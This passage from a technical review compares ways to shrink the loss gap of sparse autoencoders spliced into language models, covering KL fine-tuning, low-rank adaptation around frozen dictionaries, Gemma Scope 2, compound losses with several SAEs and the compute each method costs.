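At $k=20$ fine-tuning did worse, and its loss was still falling when the tokens ran out. Karvonen suggests that very sparse dictionaries may need more fine-tuning data or a different learning rate. This seems plausible because the choice of features matters more with only 20 latents per token, and 25 million tokens at a low learning rate may not be enough to revise a choice shaped by 475 million tokens of training on squared error. At $k=160$, by contrast, an SAE trained on reconstruction error alone was already about as good as the end-to-end one, or slightly better, and fine-tuning improved it further.

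In these experiments, "end-to-end" means KL plus reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. Neither of the end-to-end losses that Braun and colleagues tested had that reconstruction term, so Karvonen's result doesn't establish that a short fine-tune would match SAEs trained with those losses.

The comparison's numbers are harder to apply to normal practice because Karvonen, to treat the methods equally, trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, so even the reconstruction phase used unshuffled activations. That phase would normally use shuffled activations, which would probably give a better starting SAE. This should help the fine-tuned SAE against the end-to-end one, which can never use shuffled activations, but it might also leave less of a gap for fine-tuning to close. Karvonen also fine-tuned the published SAEBench dictionary with $k=80$ at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which had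 been trained on shuffled activations, and its loss still fell.

The learning rate is a second complication. Karvonen writes in the main text that decaying it to zero is important for good results, and the appendix gives the same decay for the SAEBench dictionaries. For the comparison with end-to-end training, however, the appendix gives a constant rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. This rate may have applied only to the long first phase and the end-to-end baseline. If it also covered the fine-tune, the headline comparison left out a step that Karvonen considers important, and the shortfall at $k=20$ might shrink with a decay. Anyone repeating the method should use the decay and check that the loss has flattened.

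Some of the improvement could also come from the learning-rate decay, since lowering the learning rate at the end of training usually reduces the noise in a network's weights. The cleanest control would be an SAE trained on the same final 25 million tokens with the same decay, but on reconstruction error alone. Karvonen's SAEBench comparison instead uses a reconstruction-only SAE that stopped at 475 million tokens. The extra data alone probably explains little, since doubling the training data made no noticeable difference to the local SAEs of Braun and colleagues.

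### What the reconstruction term is for

Since the aim is a smaller loss gap, one could drop reconstruction error from the final phase and train on KL alone. Karvonen tried this on the SAEBench dictionary and got practically the same validation loss as with the mixture of KL and reconstruction error, but much worse reconstruction error. Elsewhere in the paper, Karvonen calls the mixture "more effective" than KL alone, but this experiment supports that claim only for reconstruction, not for the loss gap.

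The Fisher picture explains both halves of the result. Without a reconstruction term, errors in directions to which the output is insensitive can grow large before the predictions change. Keeping the term barely increases the loss, so there is little reason to drop it. It also limits how much the SAE can rely on the alternative pathways that were a problem in KL-only training, because later layers can change their behavior less when the reconstruction stays close to the original activation.

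### KL fine-tuning can widen the loss gap

*ScopeSAE* includes an independent test of KL fine-tuning as a control experiment. For each token, its SAE reads the residual stream of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at the layer whose activation most influences the prediction, according to a gradient calculation. The researchers trained only the decoder for about 20 million tokens, with an initial learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. The loss was reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

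Fine-tuning reduced KL by 80%, from 495 to 98, and raised the loss gap from −0.20 to +0.07 nats. The KL values appear to be totals over 512-token passages, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.19 nats per token. Judged by the loss gap alone, fine-tuning made the SAE worse by 0.27 nats. However, the objective is to match the spliced model's predictions to the original model's, even where the original predicts the text less well, and fine-tuning did bring them closer.

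The 80% reduction is weak evidence about ordinary SAEs because the starting KL was so high. A plain TopK SAE in the same comparison had a KL of 109 without fine-tuning, close to ScopeSAE's KL after fine-tuning. The experiment does show that a short run can change the output distribution substantially by updating only the decoder, leaving the active latents on each token unchanged.

The effect of the fixed weight of 0.1 depends on whether the training code summed KL over each passage or averaged it over tokens, a problem that Karvonen's $\alpha$ avoids. The normalised reconstruction error of this SAE was 0.24. With passage totals, the weighted KL term would have started at 49.5, about 200 times the reconstruction error. With per-token averages, it would have started near 0.1, less than half the reconstruction error.

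### Gemma Scope 2

The best-known adopter of the step is Google. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads the input of an MLP sublayer and reproduces its output. In the technical paper for the suite, McDougall and colleagues describe training JumpReLU dictionaries on reconstruction error and then fine-tuning "a select few" of them with this loss:

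$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{M + \alpha\beta D}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{M}{D + 10^{-8}}.$$

The new quantity is $\beta$, a number that the user chooses. Since $\alpha D$ equals $M$, the numerator is $(1+\beta)M$ and the loss always has the value $M$, whatever $\beta$ is. The choice of $\beta$ affects only the gradient:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{M}{1+\beta}\Bigl(\frac{\nabla M}{M} + \beta\,\frac{\nabla D}{D}\Bigr).$$

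A 1% cut in KL now lowers the loss $\beta$ times as much as a 1% cut in reconstruction error. Setting $\beta=1$ recovers Karvonen's loss, and $\beta=0$ gives ordinary reconstruction training. With $\beta=3$, $M=2.0$ and $D=0.01$, the loss is $(2.0 + 3\times2.0)/4 = 2.0$ as before, but a 1% cut in reconstruction error lowers it by 0.005 and a 1% cut in KL lowers it by 0.015. The loss therefore still falls if reconstruction error rises by almost 3% for each 1% cut in KL.

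Karvonen's version removes a hyperparameter, and Google's adds one back in a more usable form. In a plain weighted sum, the right coefficient depends on the scale of the activations and the size of the KL divergence, so it has to be found again for each layer. In Google's version, $\beta=3$ has the same meaning at every layer and width.

Any sparsity penalty would also keep its weight, for the reason given above, but the published formula doesn't include one. In the first phase, McDougall and colleagues train with a penalty on the squared distance between L0 and a target. This penalty serves the same purpose as Karvonen's controller, but it is part of the loss. They also penalize latents that fire too often. They don't say whether these penalties stay on during the KL phase, which matters for a JumpReLU dictionary because its number of active latents can change.

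McDougall and colleagues published no comparison of a dictionary before and after KL fine-tuning. Their plots for Gemma 3 1B show how the loss gap shrinks as L0 and width increase, and they compare transcoders with and without an extra linear connection from input to output. They also don't give the value of $\beta$, the number of tokens used for fine-tuning, or a list of the dictionaries that were fine-tuned this way. Google's download page for one of the models, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, sorts the dictionaries by site, layer, width and L0, and has no label for KL fine-tuning.

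"Fine-tuned" also has a second meaning in Gemma Scope 2. For the instruction-tuned Gemma models, which Google trained further to follow requests in conversation, the researchers took the SAE for the corresponding pretrained model and continued training it on chat transcripts. Every dictionary in the suite has such a variant, so "fine-tuned" in this release usually means trained further on chat data, not on KL divergence.

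A user can measure the loss gap of any released dictionary by splicing it into the model, but can't tell how much the KL phase contributed without the dictionary from before that phase. Gemma Scope 2 is evidence that the KL loss can be used at the scale of a large release, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the loss closes there.

### Dictionary releases in 2026

Two large SAE releases for Alibaba's Qwen models describe no KL phase. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) contains 544 SAEs, which cover every layer of seven models at different sparsity settings. They are TopK dictionaries with $k$ of 50 or 100, trained on reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary loss that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. The paper describes filtering out activations with extreme norms to stabilise training, but no step that involves the model's output.

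*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second suite, for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. It closely follows the original Gemma Scope, with JumpReLU dictionaries trained on reconstruction error and an L0 penalty. The paper uses the loss gap only for evaluation. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained but generally improved the spliced model's loss. The additional latents evidently carried information that matters to the predictions but explains little variance. Reconstruction training may miss this kind of information, which a KL term rewards.

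Neither paper explains the omission. Compute is one likely reason for a suite with an SAE at every layer, since KL fine-tuning has to run the language model separately for each dictionary. Another may be that Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs improved on some SAEBench tests and got worse on others.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) replaces MLP sublayers with versions built from the model's own neurons, only some of which are active at a time, and uses the combined objective to train corrections to them. The corrections are trained for 10,000 steps on each layer's normalised reconstruction error together with KL against the original model. The learning rate is $10^{-4}$, twice Karvonen's starting value, and stays constant after a short warm-up. The transcoders had substantially higher KL than any of the neuron-based replacements, although their reconstruction error was in the same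 range. If the transcoders were trained on reconstruction alone, as is usual, some of that difference may come from the training objective rather than the choice between neurons and learned latents.

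## Low-rank adaptation of the model around a frozen dictionary

Two months before Karvonen proposed fine-tuning the dictionary, Chen and colleagues published a method that keeps the dictionary frozen and adapts the language model to it.

Earlier researchers also adapted models to suit a dictionary, but they trained the two together. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models of up to 410 million parameters while replacing their activations with sums of a few learned vectors. They got much worse results when they trained only the vectors. In *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, Lai and Heimersheim (2024) added SAE losses to the training loss of a four-layer, character-level GPT-2 trained on Shakespeare, which made its activations easier for SAEs to reconstruct.

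Training from scratch is not an option for anyone who wants to study an existing model. Chen and colleagues estimate that their method is about ten million times faster than training a model and its SAEs together. They divide the 6 trillion tokens used to train Gemma 2 2B by their own 15 million, then divide again by 0.03 because they train at most 3% as many parameters as the model has. The second division overstates the speedup, since a pass through the model takes nearly as much compute however few of its weights change. The ratio of tokens alone is 400,000, which is still a large speedup.

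### What the training changes

Chen and colleagues place the SAE after a chosen layer and freeze both the SAE and the model's own weights. They add low-rank adapters to the attention and MLP weight matrices in each layer they adapt, and train only these adapters.

For each batch of text, the original model, without the SAE or the adapters, produces the target distributions $p$. The model with the SAE spliced in and the adapters active produces $q$. The loss is the KL divergence between the two, and its gradient updates the adapters. Adapters normally have no effect at the start, so the first $q$ is the same as the spliced model's prediction without them, and training starts from the SAE's existing loss gap.

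The loss has no reconstruction term. When the adapters come only after the SAE, such a term would not affect their training, because the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ doesn't depend on them.

Training the adapters to predict the next token of the text would be simpler, but the loss could then fall either because the adapters corrected for the SAE's errors or because they learned the text better than the original model had. Tamkin and colleagues used next-token loss plus a reconstruction term to fine-tune a pretrained one-layer model with codebooks in its MLP sublayer. On a collection of children's stories, the loss fell from 1.82 before fine-tuning to 1.57 after. Fine-tuning the same model without codebooks also reached 1.57, so the improvement came from learning the stories. A KL loss doesn't reward learning the text better, because its target is the original model's prediction, whether or not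 that prediction is correct.

### Where the adapters may go

Chen and colleagues allow adapters in every layer of the model when the dictionary is TopK, but adapt only the layers after the SAE when it is JumpReLU. An adapter in an earlier layer changes the SAE's input, and a JumpReLU SAE may then activate more latents.

Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 3.0 and its value on some token is 2.9, so it stays off. If an adapter before the SAE raises the value to 3.1, the latent turns on and its decoder direction is added to the reconstruction. The KL loss doesn't penalize active latents, so training would favour such changes whenever they improved the predictions. The loss gap would then shrink partly because L0 had risen.

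With a TopK dictionary, the adapters can change which latents fire on a token but never how many. Suppose $k=2$ and the three largest values on a token are 5.0, 4.0 and 2.9. If the adapters raise the third value to 3.1, the same two latents fire. If they raise it to 4.2, that latent turns on and the one at 4.0 turns off.

The placement of the adapters also affects what the latents mean. If they are all placed after a single SAE, the SAE still receives the original model's activations, so every latent fires on the same tokens with the same strength as before, and earlier findings about when it fires still hold. Adapters placed before the SAE may change where the latents fire, even though the SAE's weights are frozen.

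The layers after the SAE receive only reconstructions, so adapters there can't recover information the SAE dropped unless it can be inferred from the rest of the reconstruction or from reconstructions at earlier tokens. Adapters before the SAE could in principle change the activation so that the $k$ active latents keep more of the information the later layers need.

The published results don't make clear whether this freedom matters much, because the SAEs tested differ in too many other ways. Chen and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 18,432 latents ($k=64$) on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, then put rank-64 adapters on all the model's layers. The original model's loss was 2.476. With the SAE spliced in, the loss was just under 2.60 before adaptation and about 2.55 after it, so the adapters closed roughly 35 to 40% of the gap. Results for the JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope, with adapters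 only in later layers, fall in a similar range.

Placing adapters only after the SAE is a practical choice for JumpReLU. One could also place them before it and add a penalty that holds L0 at its old value, like the one Karvonen used when fine-tuning ReLU dictionaries. Since the SAE is frozen, the penalty could only work by changing the model's activations, which seems worse than changing the dictionary.

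### The Gemma Scope sweeps

Chen and colleagues tested the method across different dictionaries by applying it to the JumpReLU SAEs that Google released for Gemma 2. They trained each set of adapters on 15 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, with copyrighted material removed. This was less than 1% of the 2 billion tokens they used to train their own SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They measured the loss on another million held-out tokens. Each experiment varied one property and used adapters of rank 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

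| Property varied | Held fixed | Where adapters closed the largest share |
|---|---|---|
| L0, up to about 400 | 16,000 latents, layer 12, Gemma 2 2B | Low L0 |
| Width, from 16,000 latents to about 500,000 | L0 of 68, layer 12, Gemma 2 2B | Narrow dictionaries, by a small margin |
| Layer, from 6 to 18 | L0 of 68, 16,000 latents, Gemma 2 2B | Layer 9, by a small margin |
| Model size: 2B, 9B, 27B | 16,000 latents, L0 near 70 | The largest model |

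Across all of these settings, the adapters closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. The setting left with 0.17 nats therefore had a gap of between 0.24 and 0.38 nats before adaptation. It probably used the sparsest dictionary in the sweep, since gaps widen as L0 falls.

Chen and colleagues suggest that adaptation helps most for sparse SAEs, narrow SAEs and large models because these had larger gaps to begin with. This would explain why the adapters removed more nats there, but not by itself why they removed a larger percentage, since the percentage already divides by the starting gap. Perhaps a very sparse dictionary omits more information that is common and easy to predict from the latents it keeps. An adapter could restore this information, whereas the errors of a dictionary with 400 active latents may be less structured. The sweeps don't test this explanation.

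The trend with model size matters most for applying the method to larger systems, and Chen and colleagues call it extremely promising, but it rests on three models with one SAE each. The SAEs all have about 16,000 latents, although the models' residual streams differ in width. That is seven times the width of the stream in the 2B model, but less than four times the width in the 27B model, whose stream has 4,608 dimensions. The trend could therefore be another case of narrow dictionaries gaining more, with the benefit depending on how inadequate the dictionary is for the model. A sweep across model sizes with a fixed ratio of latents to stream width would separate this explanation from an effect of model size itself.

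Higher rank reliably gave a lower final loss. Chen and colleagues also report that the adapters had not fully converged after 15 million tokens, so longer training would probably have closed a larger share of the loss gap than they report. Adapters that can act only on the reconstruction must eventually stop improving, but none of these runs was long enough to show how much of the gap they can close.

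### One layer gives most of the gain

Putting a rank-64 adapter on every later layer corrects the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat. To check how many of these adapters were necessary, Chen and colleagues adapted each layer after an SAE in Gemma 2 2B separately. Adapting just the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all later layers. The gain was smaller the further the adapted layer was from the SAE.

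This pattern makes sense if the adapters mostly correct the reconstruction. The first layer after the SAE reads $\hat{x}$ and adds its output to the residual stream, so adapters there can write a correction into the stream before the other layers read it. They do much the same job as the small low-rank map that Karvonen tried placing directly after the dictionary. An adapter five layers later cannot stop the four layers in between from using the uncorrected reconstruction, and their errors are already part of its input. Chen and colleagues conclude only that the mechanism behind the improvement may be reasonably simple.

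An adapter some way downstream can recover part of the loss by itself, but the gains from different layers overlap. If adapters on all later layers close 40% of a gap, adapters on the first of those layers alone would close about 35%, with less than a tenth of the weights.

Low-rank adaptation mostly saves storage and memory. Training the first layer after the SAE still requires backpropagating from the output through every later layer, so each step takes nearly as long as before. Adapters on the last layer would be the fastest to train, but they help least.

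The single-layer result also bears on why adaptation is so quick. Chen and colleagues found that it reached a given loss 3 to 20 times sooner than end-to-end SAE training on Gemma 2 2B, and they hypothesise that changing the entire model gives the optimiser many more degrees of freedom. A count of parameters makes this doubtful. Adapters amounting to 3% of Gemma 2 2B's 2.6 billion parameters have about 80 million weights. The SAE with 18,432 latents has

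$$2 \times 18{,}432 \times 2{,}304 \approx 85 \text{ million}.$$

The two methods therefore train about the same number of weights, and adapting a single layer gets most of the benefit with far fewer. A likelier reason is that the adapters start with an SAE that already reconstructs activations fairly well and only have to learn a correction, whereas an end-to-end SAE starts with random weights and has to learn its whole dictionary through the model's gradients. Karvonen's short fine-tune has the same advantage.

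### Which tokens improve

Chen and colleagues compared the loss on each of 15 million validation tokens, with the SAE spliced in, before and after adapting the model. The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 37% of tokens. Most changes in either direction were between 0.01 and 1 nat, and the overall improvement came mainly from decreases in that range, spread over many tokens.

Only the changes at the lower end of this range are small, though Chen and colleagues describe them all that way. A change of 0.01 nats moves the probability of the correct token by 1%, while a change of 1 nat multiplies or divides it by 2.7. On Gemma 2 2B, the average gain at a typical sparsity was a few hundredths of a nat, so it is the net result of much larger gains and losses on individual tokens.

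Even a perfect repair would raise the loss on some tokens, so the 37% may be less serious than it looks. In the earlier three-token example, splicing raised the second token's probability from 0.3 to 0.4. A perfect repair would undo this, raising the loss by 0.29 nats whenever that token came next. If the tokens occurred in the original model's proportions, this would happen 30% of the time.

Some of the increase in loss on those 37% of tokens must come from removing errors that happened to lower it. The rest may be real harm, where the adapters have moved the prediction further from the original model's. Next-token losses before and after adaptation can't separate the two, but the KL divergence from the original model at each position could, since a perfect repair would lower it to zero everywhere and a rise would always mean a worse match.

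According to the paper's list of contributions, the same experiment shows that the adapters help most on tokens with low loss. But the published histogram sorts tokens by how much their loss changed, so it supports the claim that the gain comes from many modest changes, not a claim about which tokens had low loss to begin with.

### Several dictionaries at once

Circuit analysis traces a computation through a model by finding which latents in an early layer cause which latents in later layers, so it needs latents at several layers. The natural approach is to splice in an SAE at each layer of interest, but the errors accumulate quickly. The second SAE reads activations that the first has already distorted, unlike any it saw in training, and adds its own error before the third SAE reads the result. Earlier circuit work got around this by adding each SAE's error back in, which preserves the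 model's predictions but leaves an uninterpretable part in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues tried adapting the model to all of the SAEs together. They used Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, taking TopK dictionaries with 131,072 latents and 50 active per token. TopK is necessary here, since any adapter between two SAEs comes before the second one and could change the number of latents that fire in a JumpReLU dictionary. They spaced the SAEs evenly through the model's 32 layers, inserted them all at once, and trained the adapters on 15 million tokens with the same KL loss. Their measure is the compound loss, a name they take from Lai and Heimersheim, which is the model's next-token loss with every SAE in place:

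| SAEs | Layers | Loss before adapting (nats) | Loss after adapting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.60 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 9.88 | 2.94 | 6.94 |
| 7 | every 4th, 4 to 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 | 5.05 |
| 10 | every 3rd, 3 to 30 | 9.89 | 3.36 | 6.53 |
| 15 | every 2nd, 2 to 30 | 11.00 | 5.78 | 5.22 |

Without adaptation, the model with five SAEs has a loss of nearly 10 nats, worse than that of a unigram model, which predicts every token from its overall frequency alone. With 15 SAEs, the loss is close to the 11.8 nats that would result from treating all of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens as equally likely. After adaptation, the model with three SAEs has a lower loss than the unadapted model with one.

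The increase in loss depends on which layers have SAEs as well as how many do. Inserting seven SAEs increases the loss less than inserting five, both before and after adaptation. The set of seven is the only one of the larger sets that has no SAE at layer 30, but it differs from the others at several layers, so the reason is not clear.

These numbers are total losses, unlike the gaps in the Gemma Scope sweeps. To get the share of the gap closed, one has to subtract the loss of the original Llama on the same text, which Chen and colleagues plot as a line without stating its value. If the base loss is $b$, the share for three SAEs is

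$$\frac{3.55 - 2.45}{3.55 - b}.$$

If the base loss $b$ were 2.0, the adapters would have closed 71% of the gap, and if it were 2.2, they would have closed 81%. The share for the single SAE is far more sensitive to $b$, at 58% and 88% respectively, because its whole gap is only a few tenths of a nat. For seven SAEs the choice hardly matters, with shares of 87% and 90%. Even a base loss of zero would give 64%.

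The base loss can't be taken from a study that used different text. Delisle and Tan measured 2.725 nats for Llama-3.1-8B on their text, which is higher than the adapted model's loss with one SAE or with three. With that value in the formula, the adapters would have closed 133% of the gap for three SAEs, and splicing in a single SAE would have improved the model before any adaptation.

The large shares for many SAEs are also easy to overrate because they are measured from a broken model. With seven SAEs, the adapted model's loss is still 0.53 nats higher than with one, and with 15 it is 3.53 nats higher. An increase of 0.53 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 41%. A circuit traced through seven SAEs would therefore describe a model that predicts text noticeably worse than Llama, although far better than the unadapted version.

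With several SAEs, the adapters between them and the reconstructions at earlier layers change the inputs to later SAEs. A latent at layer 28 may therefore no longer fire where it fires in the original Llama, a problem that doesn't arise with a single SAE. Chen and colleagues say they have not yet shown that their method helps find more faithful circuits.

### Later uses of frozen dictionaries

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used almost the same method for a different purpose. They trained a TopK SAE on a small reasoning model's activations and inserted it, frozen, into a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained low-rank adapters in every layer to minimize the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the SAE, and afterwards removed the SAE and kept the adapters. The resulting models did well on mathematics problems. For certain starting models, they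 reached more than 97% of the performance of versions trained by reinforcement learning, at a training cost of about one dollar.

That result is surprising, because a loss that compares a model's predictions with and without an SAE contains no information about which answers are correct. Wang, Asilis and colleagues think the SAE has learned features of reasoning and draws the model's activations towards them. Although they were not trying to reduce the loss gap, their experiment shows that adapters trained around a dictionary can change the model's behaviour even after the dictionary is removed. The adapted model without its SAE therefore can't be used as a substitute for the original.

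In *Steering-Conditioned LoRA via Sparse Autoencoders*, Ferreira, Silva and Galvão Filho also combine frozen SAEs with low-rank adapters. They use the active features to decide which adapters apply to each token, and at what rank. The aim is to specialise a model for new subjects, so the SAE is used for this selection and the later layers don't have to tolerate its errors.

*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one set of latents for a group of language models without changing the models' weights. To add a new model, it trains an encoder, a decoder and biases for that model alone, and keeps the latents and their descriptions fixed. Chen and colleagues instead adapt the model to a fixed dictionary.

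## How the methods compare, and what error they repair

Karvonen ran both main methods on the same SAE, so their results can be compared directly. The SAE was the SAEBench TopK dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and 80 active per token. Karvonen trained each method on 25 million tokens from the Pile, with a learning rate that fell linearly from $5\times10^{-5}$ to zero.

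### Several repairs on one dictionary

Fine-tuning the dictionary on KL and reconstruction error did slightly better than low-rank adapters on all layers of the model, and much better than adapters on the layers after the SAE alone. Karvonen also tried some much smaller repairs on the same SAE:

| Repair | What it trains | Improvement in loss |
|---|---|---|
| KL fine-tuning | All the SAE's weights | The largest |
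| Rank-16 adapters, all layers | The model before and after the SAE | Slightly smaller |
| Rank-16 adapters, later layers | The model after the SAE | Much smaller |
| Low-rank linear map | An add-on that corrects the reconstruction | About 60% of fine-tuning's |
| Small nonlinear network | An add-on that corrects the reconstruction | About 60% of fine-tuning's |
| Rank-2 adapters on the SAE | A small change to the SAE's weights | Over half of fine-tuning's |

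The first two results are effectively tied. Karvonen's comparison may understate how well adapters can perform, because it used rank 16, while Chen and colleagues used rank 64 and found that higher rank reliably lowered the final loss. Karvonen also gave both methods the same learning rate, although adapters often train best at a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

Adapting the first layer after an SAE gives 88% of the gain from adapting all later layers, so adapting the layers after that adds little. Most of the difference in gain between the two sets of adapters must therefore come from the adapters before the SAE. Chen and colleagues' results couldn't show whether being able to change the SAE's input mattered, because they tested it on different SAEs. Karvonen's comparison suggests that it matters a lot, at least for this dictionary.

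### What the repairs cost

Chen and colleagues found that adapting the model was 3 to 20 times faster than training an end-to-end SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama-3.2-1B. On Llama, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted model. Adaptation reaches a moderate improvement faster, but the frozen dictionary may limit how much it can reduce the loss.

Karvonen's short fine-tune took about half as long as end-to-end training and slightly less time than training adapters. It was probably faster than adapters because the backward pass can stop at the SAE when only the SAE is training, but has to continue to the first layer when every layer has an adapter.

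These speedups can't be used to rank the methods. Chen and colleagues trained their end-to-end SAEs on KL alone, while Karvonen trained his on KL plus reconstruction error. They also measured the time to reach a chosen loss, while Karvonen measured the time to process 500 million tokens.

How much compute Karvonen's method saves depends on how much the language model uses compared with the SAE. Karvonen counts a KL training step as four forward passes, with one for the original model, one for the spliced model, and a backward pass that takes about as much compute as two. End-to-end training on 500 million tokens therefore takes as much compute as ordinary forward passes over 2,000 million. With a short fine-tune, the first 475 million tokens need one pass each and the last 25 million need four, which adds up to 575 million, or 71% less.

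The measured saving is only about 50% because both runs also update the SAE. The two figures agree if one SAE update requires about 1.7 times as much computation per token as a forward pass through Gemma 2 2B. That is plausible for a dictionary with about 300 million weights and a batch of only 1,024 tokens. Karvonen could have saved more by stopping the model at layer 12 while collecting activations for reconstruction training, which doesn't use the later layers.

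For a lab that trains many dictionaries, the difference is much larger. Suppose it wants six SAEs at a model's middle layer. Ordinary training runs half the model once and uses the activations six times. End-to-end training runs the whole model separately for each SAE, at four times the cost of a forward pass. Karvonen multiplies the factors:

$$4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48.$$

This is an upper bound on the extra compute for running the language model. The original and spliced models are identical before the SAE, so a careful implementation could start the second forward pass at the SAE's layer and stop the backward pass there. A KL step would then take the compute of 2.5 forward passes instead of 4, and the factor would be 30.

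If the lab fine-tunes all six SAEs, using Karvonen's token counts and figure of four passes per KL step, the shared reconstruction phase takes half a pass for each of 475 million tokens, or 237.5 million passes. The six KL phases take 100 million passes each. The total is 837.5 million passes, 93% less than the 12,000 million for six end-to-end runs. The KL phases account for 72% of that total, although they use only 5% of each SAE's training tokens.

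Including the SAE updates, using the estimate above, reduces the wall-clock saving from 93% to 65%. Karvonen writes that savings can easily exceed 90%, but that would require a language model that needs considerably more compute relative to the SAE.

### What a correction after the SAE can repair

The small repairs help identify what is wrong with the reconstruction. The linear map and the nonlinear network take only $\hat{x}$ as input, not the original activation $x$, so they apply the same correction to any two activations with the same reconstruction.

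Such a map can fix systematic errors. If reconstructions are 10% too short along some direction, the map can stretch them in that direction. It can also fix an error in direction. If the SAE writes $(1, 0)$ whenever the true contribution is $(1, 0.2)$, the map can add a fifth of the first entry to the second. It can also restore a missing component that usually accompanies the active latents. For example, if a latent for Paris is active, the map could add the average of whatever else the model tends to represent in texts about Paris.

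The map can't restore information that is missing from the reconstruction. Suppose the SAE reconstructs both $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ as $(1, 0)$. If the two activations are equally common, the best correction is zero and the squared error stays at 0.25. If the first makes up 75% of cases, the best correction adds 0.25 to the second entry, and the average squared error falls to 0.1875. This correction reflects which activation is more common, but the map still gives the same output for both.

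A linear map applied to the reconstruction also can't adjust each decoder direction independently, because the dictionary has about 65,000 of them and Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. Fine-tuning the decoder can adjust them independently, and fine-tuning the encoder can also change which information the latents carry. One or both of these changes must account for the 40% of the improvement that the map missed. Fine-tuning only the decoder on the same SAE would show how much each contributes.

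### Why reconstruction training leaves this error behind

It is surprising that a linear map helps a TopK dictionary at all. Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error and $f$ the vector of latents, counting the decoder bias as a latent that is always on. When the decoder minimises squared error, $e$ is uncorrelated with every latent, so $\mathbb{E}[e f^\top] = 0$. Otherwise a small change to some decoder direction would reduce the squared error. A linear map on $\hat{x}$ is a restricted change to the decoder, so it can't reduce the squared error any further.

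One might think that the map helps by giving more weight to the directions that matter for the output. Suppose the KL divergence were exactly $\tfrac12 e^\top F e$, with the same sensitivity matrix $F$ for every token. Changing the decoder by $\Delta$ changes the average KL by

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Delta^\top F\,\mathbb{E}[e f^\top]\bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Delta f)^\top F\,(\Delta f)\bigr].$$

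The first term is zero because the error is uncorrelated with the latents, and the second can't be negative. So if sensitivity were uneven across directions but constant across tokens, no change to the decoder alone could help. The choice of active latents that minimizes squared error would still differ from the one that minimizes KL, but for a given set of active latents, the same decoder would minimize both.

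The map's gain must therefore come from something else, most likely that $F$ changes from one context to the next. Suppose a latent fires equally often in two kinds of context. The true component along some direction is 1.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, and the sensitivity to errors along that direction is 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A decoder trained on squared error writes 1.0, which is off by 0.2 in both contexts and gives an average KL of 0.101 nats. Writing 1.196 instead lowers the average KL to 0.004 nats, because it is almost exactly right in the first context, where errors matter more. The average squared error nearly doubles, from 0.040 to 0.078.

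This fits Karvonen's finding that fine-tuning on KL alone gave about the same loss as the combined objective but much worse reconstruction. Alternatively, real errors may be too large for the quadratic formula, or the decoder may not have fully converged before the repair. Either would also leave something for a linear map to correct.

In its fine-tuning experiment, *ScopeSAE* lowered KL by training only the decoder, and rescaled every decoder direction to unit length every ten steps. Fine-tuning therefore had little room to change the size of any latent's contribution, so most of the improvement must have come from turning the directions or changing the bias. The starting KL was unusually high, though, so an ordinary dictionary may need a different mix of changes.

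### Why the gains don't add up

Combining the methods improves little on using one alone, which suggests that they repair much of the same error. Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE and then trained either the linear map or the small network on top of it, but neither added much. Combinations with adapters on the language model also gave little extra improvement.

Suppose fine-tuning alone reduces a gap of 0.100 nats to 0.060, and a linear map alone reduces it to 0.076. If the gains added up, using both would reduce the gap to 0.036. Karvonen's results imply that using both would leave it close to 0.060.

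The linear map was almost guaranteed to add little after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can make any change to the decoder that the map could. The nonlinear network is a better test, because it can do things that no decoder can, such as changing one latent's contribution only when another is active. It also added almost nothing after fine-tuning, and used alone it did no better than the linear map. So the remaining gap doesn't seem to be a simple function of the reconstruction.

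Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a common source of error that is easy to correct. The strongest evidence for this is that rank-2 adapters achieve more than half of the gain. If both of the SAE's weight matrices get one, the adapters have about 271,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the SAE's 302 million. A rank-2 change to a matrix can alter its output only within a two-dimensional space, so much of the correction must be shared across many latents.

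Full fine-tuning closes 20 to 50% of the loss gap across Karvonen's experiments. If a fixed linear map achieved 60% of that improvement in every experiment, it would close about 12 to 30% of the gap. At least half of the gap would remain after either repair.

### Shrinkage

One known systematic error comes from the L1 penalty in ReLU dictionaries. Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length one, and let its true value be $a$. Training chooses the value $f$ that minimises

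$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a true value of 5 becomes 4.5 and a true value of 1 becomes 0.5. This effect is called shrinkage or feature suppression.

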